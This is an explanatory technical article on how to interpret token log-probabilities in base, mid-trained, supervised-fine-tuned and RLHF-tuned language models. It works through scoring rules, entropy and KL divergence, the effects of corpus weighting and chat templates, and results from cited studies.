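# What token log-probabilities mean in base and RLHF-tuned language models

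## Log-probabilities, base models and tuned models

A language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The natural logarithm of that probability is the token's log-probability. Developers first make a base model by training the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Most then train it further on example answers, on human preferences between answers, or on tasks that a program can check. The result is a tuned model, the kind used in chat assistants. Base and tuned models output log-probabilities in the same format, but the numbers don't necessarily mean the same thing in both.

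Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, shows the difference by asking models for a random integer from 1 to 30 and computing the probability of each answer. The base version of Google's gemma-3-4b gave a nearly even distribution. Its total variation distance from uniform (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions) was 0.135, so no integer can have had a probability above 0.168, compared with 0.033 for each integer in a uniform distribution. The tuned version, with "Answer: " already written at the start of its reply, gave 17 a probability of 1.000.

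For both models, a token's probability is by construction the chance that software drawing tokens according to the model's probabilities will print that token, so 1.000 is the chance that it will print 17. Ansari checked this on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. By calculation, 15.0% of its replies should have been a bare integer in the requested range, and 14.4% of 5,000 actual draws were. Among those valid replies, the most common integer had a calculated share of 57.9% and an actual share of 58.7%. These probabilities describe only the model's own output, but people who read log-probabilities usually want to learn about something else, such as the text that people write, the range of reasonable answers, or the chance that an answer is right.

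Some of the gap between the two gemma models may come from the prompts, because the base model saw two worked examples and the tuned model saw its usual chat formatting. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) removed that difference by giving the base and tuned versions of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, identical prompts on five tasks. Each task asked for one draw from a stated distribution. The top answer had a mean probability of 0.59 in the base model and 0.85 in the tuned one, so further training changes the probabilities even when the input stays the same.

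### From logits to the probability of a text

The last layer of a language model produces one real number for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that are positive and sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a toy vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, since only the differences between logits matter. The log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which have the same differences as the logits. They are measured in nats, and a gap of one nat means that one token is about 2.72 times as probable as the other.

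A log-probability of 0 means certainty, −0.105 means a probability of 0.90, −0.693 means 0.50, −2.3 means 0.10 and −4.6 means 0.01. The scale stretches out small probabilities, so the step from 0.01 to 0.001 is as large as the step from 0.10 to 0.01.

For a sequence of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_L$, the chain rule of probability multiplies the probability of each token given all those before it, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

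$$\log P(w_1, \dots, w_L) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(w_l \mid w_1, \dots, w_{l-1})$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make a sequence with probability 0.36, or a log-probability of −1.02. Long texts are always improbable. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003, so comparisons between texts of different lengths normally use the average log-probability per token.

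The sum also has to include the end of the answer. If a tokeniser splits "17" into "1" and "7", every text that begins with 17 also begins with 1, so the probability of "1" includes that of "17". Ansari therefore multiplied each integer's probability by the probability that the model stops right after it, which makes the answers mutually exclusive.

Tokens do not always line up with words. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4's tokeniser splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3's treats 940 as one token but splits 941 into "9" and "41". The same string can also correspond to several token sequences. In most tokenisers, "17" at the start of a line and "17" after a space are different tokens with very different probabilities, and a model could in principle spell the number digit by digit even where a single token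 for it exists. The probability of an answer is the sum over all these sequences, so scoring only one can give a number that looks reasonable but is badly wrong. Ansari added up the forms with and without the space but left out the unusual splits, so the totals are lower bounds.

Models also give some probability to words that are not valid answers. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) wrote sentences in which someone picks a coloured marble from a bag and the next word should name the colour. They summed the probabilities of the capitalised, uncapitalised and spaced forms of the two colour words. On average, the two colours together received 0.38 of the probability in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 in the tuned and specially prompted version. A base model has many other grammatical ways to continue the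 sentence. Comparing the raw probability of "red" across the two versions would therefore mix up how likely a colour word is with how the probability divides between the colours. Rescaling the two colours' probabilities to sum to 1 isolates the division.

### Entropy, cross-entropy, KL divergence, perplexity and temperature

One of these marble sentences can illustrate the arithmetic for most of the standard measures. The bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, so the probability of red is 0.502. OpenAI's gpt-4o, a tuned model from 2024, gave red a probability of 0.997. Here $p$ is the distribution that the bag implies and $q$ is the model's, with the remaining 0.003 on blue.

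Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, where the surprise of an outcome is its negative log-probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x)$$

The bag's entropy is 0.693 nats, or one bit, which is the maximum for two options. The entropy of the model's distribution is about 0.02 nats.

Cross-entropy is the average surprise when outcomes come from $p$ but the log-probabilities come from $q$:

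$$H(p, q) = -\sum_x p(x) \log q(x)$$

Here the cross-entropy is 2.89 nats, nearly all of it from the blue marbles, which are drawn half the time but have almost no probability under the model. Next-token training also minimises cross-entropy. In training, $p$ is unknown and only the token that came next in the corpus is available, so the loss at each position is the negative log-probability of that token. This is 0.105 if the model gave the token a probability of 0.90, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

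KL divergence is the part of the cross-entropy that comes from the mismatch between the two distributions, after subtracting the entropy that $p$ has anyway:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = H(p, q) - H(p)$$

For the marbles this is 2.20 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.67 nats, because the average is then taken over the model's own outputs, which are almost all red, so the low probability it gives to blue has little effect. The order is important later because reinforcement learning usually penalises divergence in one particular order.

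Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token of a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{l=1}^{N} \log q(w_l \mid w_1, \dots, w_{l-1})\right)$$

You can read perplexity as the number of equally likely options that would be as surprising. Over many draws from the bag, a model that gave each colour its correct probability would have a perplexity of 2 on the colour word. The figures for gpt-4o give a perplexity of about 18, although the choice is between only two words.

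Temperature belongs to sampling. It is a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, and lower ones sharpen it until, near zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. With the toy logits 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability from 0.665 to 0.506. Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o to pick one of two options with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30, and found a gap of more than 14 nats between the logits, or odds of over a million to one. Getting a 70/30 split from a 14-nat gap requires a temperature near 17, but the model's API accepted at most 2, where the favoured option would still have a probability of 0.999.

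When an answer is several tokens long, temperature applies separately at each position. Dividing the whole answer's log-probability by $T$ and renormalising over the candidate answers is not equivalent, because the softmax denominator changes with the tokens already written. Ansari recomputed the denominator from the stored logits at each step.

### How a base model becomes a tuned model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the change with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, Meta's base model, and Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, both begin their continuations with George W. Bush. The base model then produces a clause about the governor of Florida, followed by fragments of what look like web pages and encyclopedia entries. The tuned model finishes the sentence, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

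Pre-training produces the base model by minimising next-token cross-entropy over a huge corpus of websites, books, articles and code. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model with the same loss on chosen prompts paired with good answers.

Preference training starts from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of several answers is best, and developers fit a reward model that scores answers in line with those judgements. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The reward model scores a whole answer, whereas SFT has a target for every token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but trains the language model on them without a separate reward model.

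Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with a check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. The online text of Lambert's RLHF Book traces the name to work on Tülu 3 in autumn 2024. It reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the model that made the method famous, took 147,000 GPU hours, against 2.8 million for pre-training the base model. Reinforcement learning's share has grown since. Both kinds of reinforcement learning turn the distribution over tokens into a policy, a rule for acting that the reward has reshaped.

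People often say "RLHF model" for any model that has been through some or all of this training, which has caused confusion. In 2022 a writer using the name Janus published a post titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The model put extremely high probabilities on particular phrasings when many others would have been suitable. This concentration on a few outputs is called mode collapse. The post now carries a correction and a shorter title, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, because it emerged that OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, describes the actual method as fine-tuning on highly rated samples, a form of SFT.

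Newer comparisons of "base" with "instruct" models can also group different tuning methods together. Of the three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had RLHF, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had several stages of tuning that included DPO, and Mistral's public description of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 mentions supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but not RLHF. A better design is to tune one base model in different ways. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) did this with Llama 3.1, comparing the base model with an SFT version, a DPO version, a version trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and Meta's own tuned release. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, every tuned version favoured 7 more strongly than the base model did. Of the tuned versions, the SFT version was closest to an even spread.

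Tuned models are also designed to take input in a chat template, a fixed arrangement of special tokens that marks where the system instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of multiple-choice questions, these tokens are the only difference between the prompts for base and tuned models. They are part of the context, so all of a tuned model's probabilities are conditional on them. The prompt format can matter quite a lot. When Jang and colleagues gave tuned Qwen2.5-7B a plain prompt with three worked examples, the mean total variation distance between its answers and the requested distributions was 0.46. With the chat template and no examples, the distance was 0.54.

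A template can also change where the answer appears. By default, the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Ansari found that Qwen3-0.6B assigns a probability of 0.99965 to the marker that opens this reasoning as the first token of the reply. The probability of any valid integer at that position is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, although the model may well write an integer a few hundred tokens later. Ansari had to close the reasoning block in the template to get a useful measurement.

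### Three ways to read the number

On one reading, a token's probability is the model's prediction of how often that token comes next in passages that begin the same way. These predictions can be tested on text the model did not write.

A second interpretation treats the probabilities as a distribution over possible answers. It applies when several answers are acceptable, when a group of people would disagree, or when the prompt sets the proportions, as in the bag of marbles example. In these cases, the model's probabilities should match the proportions of the different answers.

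When a question has a right answer, the probability can also represent confidence that the answer is correct. The test is calibration, which means that answers with a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

These readings can imply different probabilities for the same prompt. If most web pages that raise some question repeat a popular mistake, the mistake should get a high probability as a prediction of web text but a low one as a measure of correctness. The conflict is milder when the prompt asks for a random digit. Ansari cites surveys by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka and others in which 28.4% of 1,770 people, asked for a number from 0 to 9, chose 7. A model that predicted those people well would give 7 a probability of 0.284, while one that treated every digit as equally likely would give it 0.10. The confidence reading doesn't imply any particular value, because no digit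 is the correct answer.

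## Base models: probability as an estimate of what text comes next

A base model's probability for a token estimates how often that token follows such a context in the training corpus. This is a consequence of the loss that training minimises. Suppose that one context occurs 100 times in a corpus, and that token A follows it 70 times, token B 20 times and token C 10 times. A model that gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an average loss of

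$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.802 \text{ nats}$$

A more confident model, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for A, B and C, has an average loss of 0.972 nats. Its loss is 0.251 nats lower each time A comes next, but 1.386 nats higher each time B does and 0.693 nats higher each time C does. Over the 100 occurrences, its total loss is 17.1 nats higher, or 0.171 nats per occurrence.

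### Why the loss is lowest at the corpus frequencies

Recall that cross-entropy is the entropy $H(p)$ of the corpus frequencies $p$ plus the KL divergence from them to the model's probabilities $q$. Training cannot change $H(p)$, which is 0.802 nats in the example, because it depends only on the corpus. It can only reduce the KL divergence, which is 0.171 nats for the overconfident model. The KL divergence is never negative. Since $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$,

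$$-\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \le \sum_x p(x) \left( \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1 \right) \le 0$$

where the sums run over the tokens that occur in the corpus after this context. Both sides reach zero only when $q(x) = p(x)$ for every token, so the corpus frequencies give the lowest possible loss.

Training moves the model's probabilities toward the token frequencies by changing each logit in the direction that lowers the loss. With a softmax, the slope of the average loss with respect to the logit of token $i$ is $q_i - p_i$, the model's probability for the token minus its frequency. If the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and their frequencies are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the slopes are 0.2, −0.15 and −0.05, so a training step lowers the logit of A and raises those of B and C. The slopes are all zero when the probabilities match the frequencies.

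Statisticians call a rule with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) defines it as a rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probabilities she actually believes. The logarithmic score, which is the log-probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is strictly proper, and its associated divergence is the KL divergence.

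Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If training rewarded a model with the probability of the token that came next, rather than its logarithm, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the example would score 0.54 on average, while a probability of 1 on A would score 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery give this linear score as an example of an improper rule. Counting how often the top token is right doesn't work either, because both models in the example would score 0.70. The logarithm is also close to the only choice for language modelling. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result by Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, every proper score that depends only on the probability of the actual outcome is a rescaled log-probability plus a term that the forecast cannot affect.

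A language model uses one set of parameters to predict the next token in an enormous number of contexts. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives a theorem for this case. If a score is strictly proper, the expected loss over all contexts is lowest only when the forecast after each context equals the true conditional distribution, except in contexts that have zero probability. The theorem assumes that the loss is averaged over the whole source of the data and that the forecast after each context can be chosen freely. A real network has a finite corpus and a limited number of parameters, and its training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The theorem therefore identifies the target of training, but how close a particular model gets has to be measured.

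### Contexts that are not in the corpus

A language model that copied the corpus frequencies exactly would have memorised its corpus and would do very badly on new text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible sequences of ten tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models whose pre-training corpus has about $6 \times 10^{12}$ tokens. Even if nearly all of the possible sequences are nonsense, most sensible ones never occur in a corpus of that size, and many others occur only once. For a context that occurs once, the corpus frequency is 1 for the token that followed and 0 for every other token.

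What people want from a base model is an estimate for further text from the same sources, and developers measure this as the loss on text that they kept out of training. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the held-out text was the company's own code. OpenAI fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

to smaller models, where $C$ is the training compute, and it predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The constant $c$ is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI used. In theory it corresponds to the entropy of the text, though a fitted constant would also include any other error that extra compute doesn't remove.

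To predict well after a new context, it helps to know what kind of document the context comes from. The laws of probability give the form of the ideal prediction:

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_d P(d \mid \text{context}) \, P(\text{next} \mid \text{context}, d)$$

Here $d$ runs over kinds of document, or over authors. Suppose 80% of the documents containing the question "Can you teach an old dog new tricks?" are collections of sayings, where the next word is "No" 90% of the time. The other 20% are dog-training guides, where "No" follows 10% of the time. The right probability for "No" is then 0.74. If the question comes after a sentence about treats and clickers, and that sentence is ten times as common in training guides as in collections of sayings, the probability that the document is a training guide rises from 0.20 to 0.71. The right probability for "No" falls to 0.33, even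 though the question and the facts about dogs are the same.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the same Janus who wrote about mode collapse, builds a general account of base models on this idea. Janus argues that most prompts that produce coherent text never appear in the training data, but a network that learns the rules by which language combines familiar parts can continue a situation that nobody has described before. The essay calls such a network a simulator. Its characters can pursue goals, but the network itself has no preference among the characters it predicts. Training also does not reward the network for steering the text, because the next context comes from the corpus whatever the network predicted, so a prediction affects only its own loss.

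*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) extends the account from authors to the world around them. It compares the collection of training data to a camera. Events lead people to write things on the internet, and developers scrape, filter and tokenise some of the results. A good predictor of the final tokens would have to estimate their hidden causes. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a model could do this well by simulating one author at a time, because what a person writes depends on their surroundings. They also point out that a prompt is only an observation. Putting "New York Times" above an article does not establish that the newspaper published it, because those words appear on many other pages. The model's probabilities should reflect all the kinds of page on which the prompt could occur.

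The formula for the ideal prediction follows from probability theory, and the scoring-rule argument shows that no other prediction has a lower expected loss. The claim that trained networks contain hidden variables for authors or for the state of the world is conjecture. Low loss can't confirm it, because two networks that compute in completely different ways have the same loss if they output the same probabilities. Hubinger and colleagues list several rival hypotheses, including that the network is a loose collection of heuristics or an agent that tries to minimise its own loss, and they call the predictive account plausible for the models of the time. Janus's claims apply only if the network has really learned the prediction objective, and they mostly concern the limit of very low loss. The difference between these hypotheses matters most for strange prompts. Networks that give similar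 probabilities on ordinary text may give different ones there, and low loss on the corpus is little reason to trust any of those predictions.

### Likely text and true statements

Cross-entropy contains no term for truth, so a popular mistake can be the best prediction. Janus describes a base model as optimised for realism, which includes predicting people's mistakes. A user who wants correct answers from a base model has to write a prompt whose likely continuation is a correct answer, such as a list of questions already answered correctly.

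OpenAI compared versions of GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions to which false answers are common. OpenAI calls the benchmark's incorrect answers "statistically appealing". One question asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and the wrong options repeat the saying that you can't. GPT-4 answered it correctly. Another question describes a guitarist and singer named Elvis, the son of an actor, and asks for his surname. The correct answer is Perkins, but GPT-4 chose Presley, which is the likely text after "Elvis".

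The base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but the RLHF version did much better. On multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams, however, the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 had about the same average score. This suggests that the base model could already predict many of the correct TruthfulQA answers but gave more probability to popular wrong ones when the question looked like casual writing. If RLHF had mainly added knowledge, the exam scores should have risen too. In an exam paper, the correct answer is usually the likely text, which may partly explain why OpenAI found the base model's answer probabilities well calibrated on exam-style questions.

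OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the improvement could come from training on the test questions. The comparison is also from 2023 and covers one model. It illustrates the difference between likely text and true statements well, but its numbers may not carry over to newer base models. Developers now put much more question-and-answer data into base training, and training on millions of correct answers changes the probabilities a base model assigns to the text that follows a question.

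### Rare tokens

Training determines large probabilities much more precisely than small ones. Suppose a token's true probability after some context is one in a million, and the model assigns it one in 100,000. The log-probability is then −11.5 instead of −13.8, but the error adds only about seven millionths of a nat to the expected loss. The overconfident model's error at the start of the section added 0.171 nats, roughly 25,000 times as much.

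If the model made the same mistake for 10,000 tokens, they would receive a tenth of the total probability instead of a hundredth. This would raise the loss by 0.071 nats, enough for training to push strongly against it. The loss therefore constrains the total probability of rare tokens fairly well, but only weakly constrains how that probability is divided among them. Limited data makes this worse, since 100 occurrences of a context are too few to distinguish a frequency of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. Softmax also never outputs exactly zero, so even a token that never follows a context in the corpus gets some probability. A very negative log-probability from a base model is good evidence that a continuation is rare, but a poor estimate of its actual frequency.

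### Deduplication and weighting

Corpus frequency also depends on how the developer builds the corpus. Suppose 50 of the 70 cases of token A in the earlier example come from copies of a single web page. If the developer keeps only one copy, the counts become 21, 20 and 10, and the best probabilities are 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20. Suppose instead the developer keeps all the copies and includes each document containing token B seven times because these documents look like good writing. The counts become 70, 140 and 10, and B is now the most likely token, at 0.64.

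In general, if document $d$ has weight $w_d$ and contains token $x$ after context $c$ a total of $n_d(c, x)$ times, the loss is lowest at

$$q(x \mid c) = \frac{\sum_d w_d \, n_d(c, x)}{\sum_d \sum_y w_d \, n_d(c, y)}$$

The proper-scoring argument still holds. The model estimates frequencies in the weighted corpus, which may differ a lot from frequencies on the web.

Olmo 3 is a good case study because its developers published the data and the recipe. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates and sorted the web text into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. They chose each topic's share by training many tiny models on different mixtures and finding the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on a set of benchmark tasks. The chosen mixture has much more text about science, mathematics, technology and software than the original pool. Within each topic, they repeated the best documents and left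 out the worst. In one of their examples, the bottom 40% of documents are left out and the top 5% appear seven times.

Quality here is a score from a classifier, a small model that rates documents. Its examples of good text came from four datasets, including UltraChat and WildChat, which consist of chatbot conversations, and its examples of bad text were a sample of ordinary web pages. Web text that resembles a helpful explanation or a chatbot's reply should therefore tend to score higher and get more weight. So Olmo 3's pre-training already leans slightly towards the style of a tuned model, before anyone deliberately adds instruction data.

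### Mid-training and current "base" models

After pre-training, many developers continue with the same loss on a smaller and more carefully selected set of data, a stage called mid-training. The result still counts as a base model. Olmo 3's mid-training set has 100 billion tokens, and summing the published sources by type gives this composition:

| Type of data | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Web pages | 27.4% |
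| Code, half of it synthetic | 20.0% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Synthetic reasoning traces | 8.3% |
| Instruction data, labelled synthetic | 6.1% |
| Scientific PDFs | 5.0% |

Ettinger and colleagues label the sources of more than half of the tokens as synthetic, and they used tuned models to write much of this text. GPT-4o-mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini produced some of the reasoning traces. Minimising cross-entropy on such text trains the base model to predict what tuned models write, including the phrasings they use unusually often and their narrower range of answers.

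The instruction data includes 1.1 billion tokens from the SFT set for Tülu 3, the tuned model in the earlier George W. Bush example. Ettinger and colleagues removed the chat template's special tokens and separated the messages with blank lines, a format they chose after comparing it with the special tokens in small experiments. The Olmo 3 base model has therefore already trained on typical SFT data. They did this deliberately, since one aim of the stage was to prepare the model for later tuning.

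Mid-training uses under 2% of the total tokens but has a disproportionately large effect on the model. In one of the team's small trials, training a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics, mixed with the same amount of web text, raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 38.2 points. The order of training also matters. The scoring-rule argument treats the corpus as one pool, but mid-training comes near the end, when the loss is no longer measured mainly on web text. Ettinger and colleagues kept some web pages and PDFs in the mixture to stop the model drifting too far from its original distribution. They also removed benchmark questions mainly from the late stages, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

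Both the practice and its blurring of the categories predate Olmo 3. OpenAI included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pre-training data, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a specialised mixture used late in the training of the previous Olmo generation. According to *OLMoTrace* (2025), which describes a tool that matches a model's output to its training data, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct had 34 billion tokens of mid-training data and 1.6 billion tokens for all its later tuning. Olmo 3's mid-training included 6.1 billion tokens of instruction data, nearly four times as much as that entire tuning set. The two generations differ in other ways, but a base model from late 2025 can have been trained on more instruction data than an earlier tuned model was during tuning.

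Olmo 3's base model estimates a filtered and reweighted corpus rather than a raw one, and its final training stage contains a lot of model-written text. How much this matters depends on the prompt, because the model makes a separate estimate for each kind of context. Halfway through a newspaper article or a forum argument, most of the relevant training text is still human writing, so treating the probabilities as estimates of a raw corpus is probably still reasonable. After a bare question or a mathematics problem, the relevant text includes millions of synthetic answers, so a high probability may mean only that a tuned model would usually answer that way.

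Outsiders cannot work this out for most other base models, because developers often release the weights without the training data. Comparisons between base and tuned versions, such as the one Jang and colleagues made with Qwen2.5-7B, are therefore less certain. If the base version had already been trained on instruction data, the gap between the two would reflect only the later tuning, and could be smaller than the gap between a tuned model and one trained only on human text.

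## Supervised fine-tuning: the same loss on chosen answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the cross-entropy loss of base training but applies it to demonstrations, which are prompts paired with chosen answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the loss as

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

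where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the answer before token $t$. The scoring-rule argument carries over, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. But the data now consist of answers by particular people or particular models, and a token's probability estimates how often they would write it at that point.

In the earlier example, the right probability for "No" after "Can you teach an old dog new tricks?" was 0.74, because the question mostly appeared in collections of sayings. If only 5% of the demonstration writers would begin their answer with "No", SFT changes the target to 0.05. The target would be high again if most of the writers believed the saying.

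### The chat template as context

SFT data normally uses a chat template, and the template's special tokens are evidence about what kind of document the model is predicting. A bare question could come from a quiz, a forum or a collection of sayings. The special tokens appear in every SFT example and hardly anywhere on the web, so after SFT they leave little doubt that the text is a conversation like those in the SFT set. Log-probabilities for the same answer with and without the template therefore estimate how likely it is in two different populations of text.

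SFT also trains the model's probability of ending its answer. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a small OLMo 2 base model trains on No Robots, about 10,000 examples written by people. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it writes short answers and stops. Stopping may be harder to learn from long answers, because the stop token occurs once among thousands of others. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on reasoning traces of up to 10,000 tokens, and the models trained on each example once finished only 24% of their answers within a limit of 30,000 tokens.

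### Tokens that the loss leaves out

Developers usually mask the prompt, leaving its tokens out of the loss. Lambert writes that in conversations with several turns, some developers count only the last reply, while others count every assistant reply and mask only the user's messages. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Polish language model trained with control tokens masked as well.

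The model still gives every token of the user's message a probability, but SFT with masking sets no target for it. These probabilities come from earlier training, but SFT still shifts them, because updates that improve the answers change the same parameters that produce the probabilities of user tokens. No loss corrects the shift.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models predict what users type, using held-out messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The models were given no description of the user's goal. Llama 3 8B Base had a perplexity of 98.29, and the Instruct version, prompted to play a user, had 26.19. When the base model was trained to write the user's turns instead of the assistant's, its perplexity was 5.60. On geometric average, this retrained model gave each token about 4.7 times the probability that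 the Instruct model did. Training on WildChat explains some of the difference, but on PRISM, a different set of conversations, the retrained model still had a lower perplexity than the Instruct model, 14.92 against 40.25.

The base models' results probably depend a lot on how well they handled an unfamiliar format. The base Llama 3.2 1B had a perplexity of 37.68 on WildChat, far lower than that of the much larger 8B base model. These figures therefore don't show that ordinary tuning teaches a model about users.

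Some developers give prompt tokens a reduced weight instead of masking them. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, note that some fine-tuning services let customers set this weight, and that OpenAI had removed the option from its service. They found that when the demonstration answers were short, weights of 0.01 to 0.5 worked better on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks, while weights near 1 worked better on benchmarks with long answers. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, found that including the instructions in the loss helped most when instructions were long and answers short, or when there were few training examples. They attribute the gain to reduced overfitting. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), a later comparison across five models, favours a low-to-moderate weight on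 the prompt.

Any weight above zero gives user tokens a target again. Multiplying the loss at a position by a positive constant doesn't move its minimum, so the size of the weight only changes how strongly training pushes the model towards that target. You can't tell from a released model what weight its developer used, so the log-probability of a user's message is hard to interpret without the training recipe.

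### One answer per prompt, several passes

SFT sets often contain a single answer for each prompt, so any spread in the model's probabilities has to come from similar prompts with different answers. Suppose 100 prompts each ask for a short explanation of a scientific term. In the demonstrations, 80 answers open with a definition (style A) and 20 with an everyday example (style B), and nothing in the prompts predicts which. A model that generalises over the prompts gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. A model that memorises each prompt might give 0.99 to the style it saw there. Suppose that on a new prompt it also gives 0.99 to the style used for the most similar training prompt.

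| Model | Probability of A on a new prompt | Loss on training prompts | Loss on new prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generalises | 0.8 | 0.50 nats | 0.50 nats |
| Memorises | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.01 nats | 1.48 nats |

The memorising model has the lower training loss, so training pushes towards it. On new prompts, the style it copies matches the demonstrators' choice 68% of the time, and the loss on each mismatch is 4.6 nats. The model's probabilities are wrong for individual prompts, but its average probability for A on new prompts is 0.79, so counting styles over many sampled answers would not reveal the problem.

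Base training goes through most of its text only once, so the model usually predicts a passage before training on it, and the training loss stays close to the loss on unseen text. From the second pass of SFT onward, the model is predicting answers it has already trained on, so the training loss can fall below the loss on unseen answers.

Kopiczko and colleagues measured how repeating training examples affects the Olmo 3 7B base model. Each training run had 51,200 updates, with one example per update. The runs differed in the number of distinct examples and the number of passes over them. The benchmarks were two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

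| Passes | Different examples | Top token correct on training answers | Average benchmark accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 78.8% | 22.6% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% |

With more passes, the loss on the training answers approached zero, so the model gave nearly every token in them a probability close to 1. On 1,000 held-out examples, the loss rose while the entropy fell, meaning the model became more confident but worse at predicting the answers. Its benchmark accuracy still more than doubled. Much of the gain may come from learning to end its answers, since the models trained for 32 passes finished about 89% of theirs and an unfinished answer usually scores nothing.

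Earlier work found the same pattern. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's SFT versions of GPT-3 began to overfit after one pass, but further passes improved their reward-model scores and human ratings, and OpenAI trained them for 16 passes. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), 20 passes raised the perplexity of the test answers to 16, while accuracy stayed above 70%. So a developer who wants a useful assistant has good reason to accept a model that predicts the demonstrations badly.

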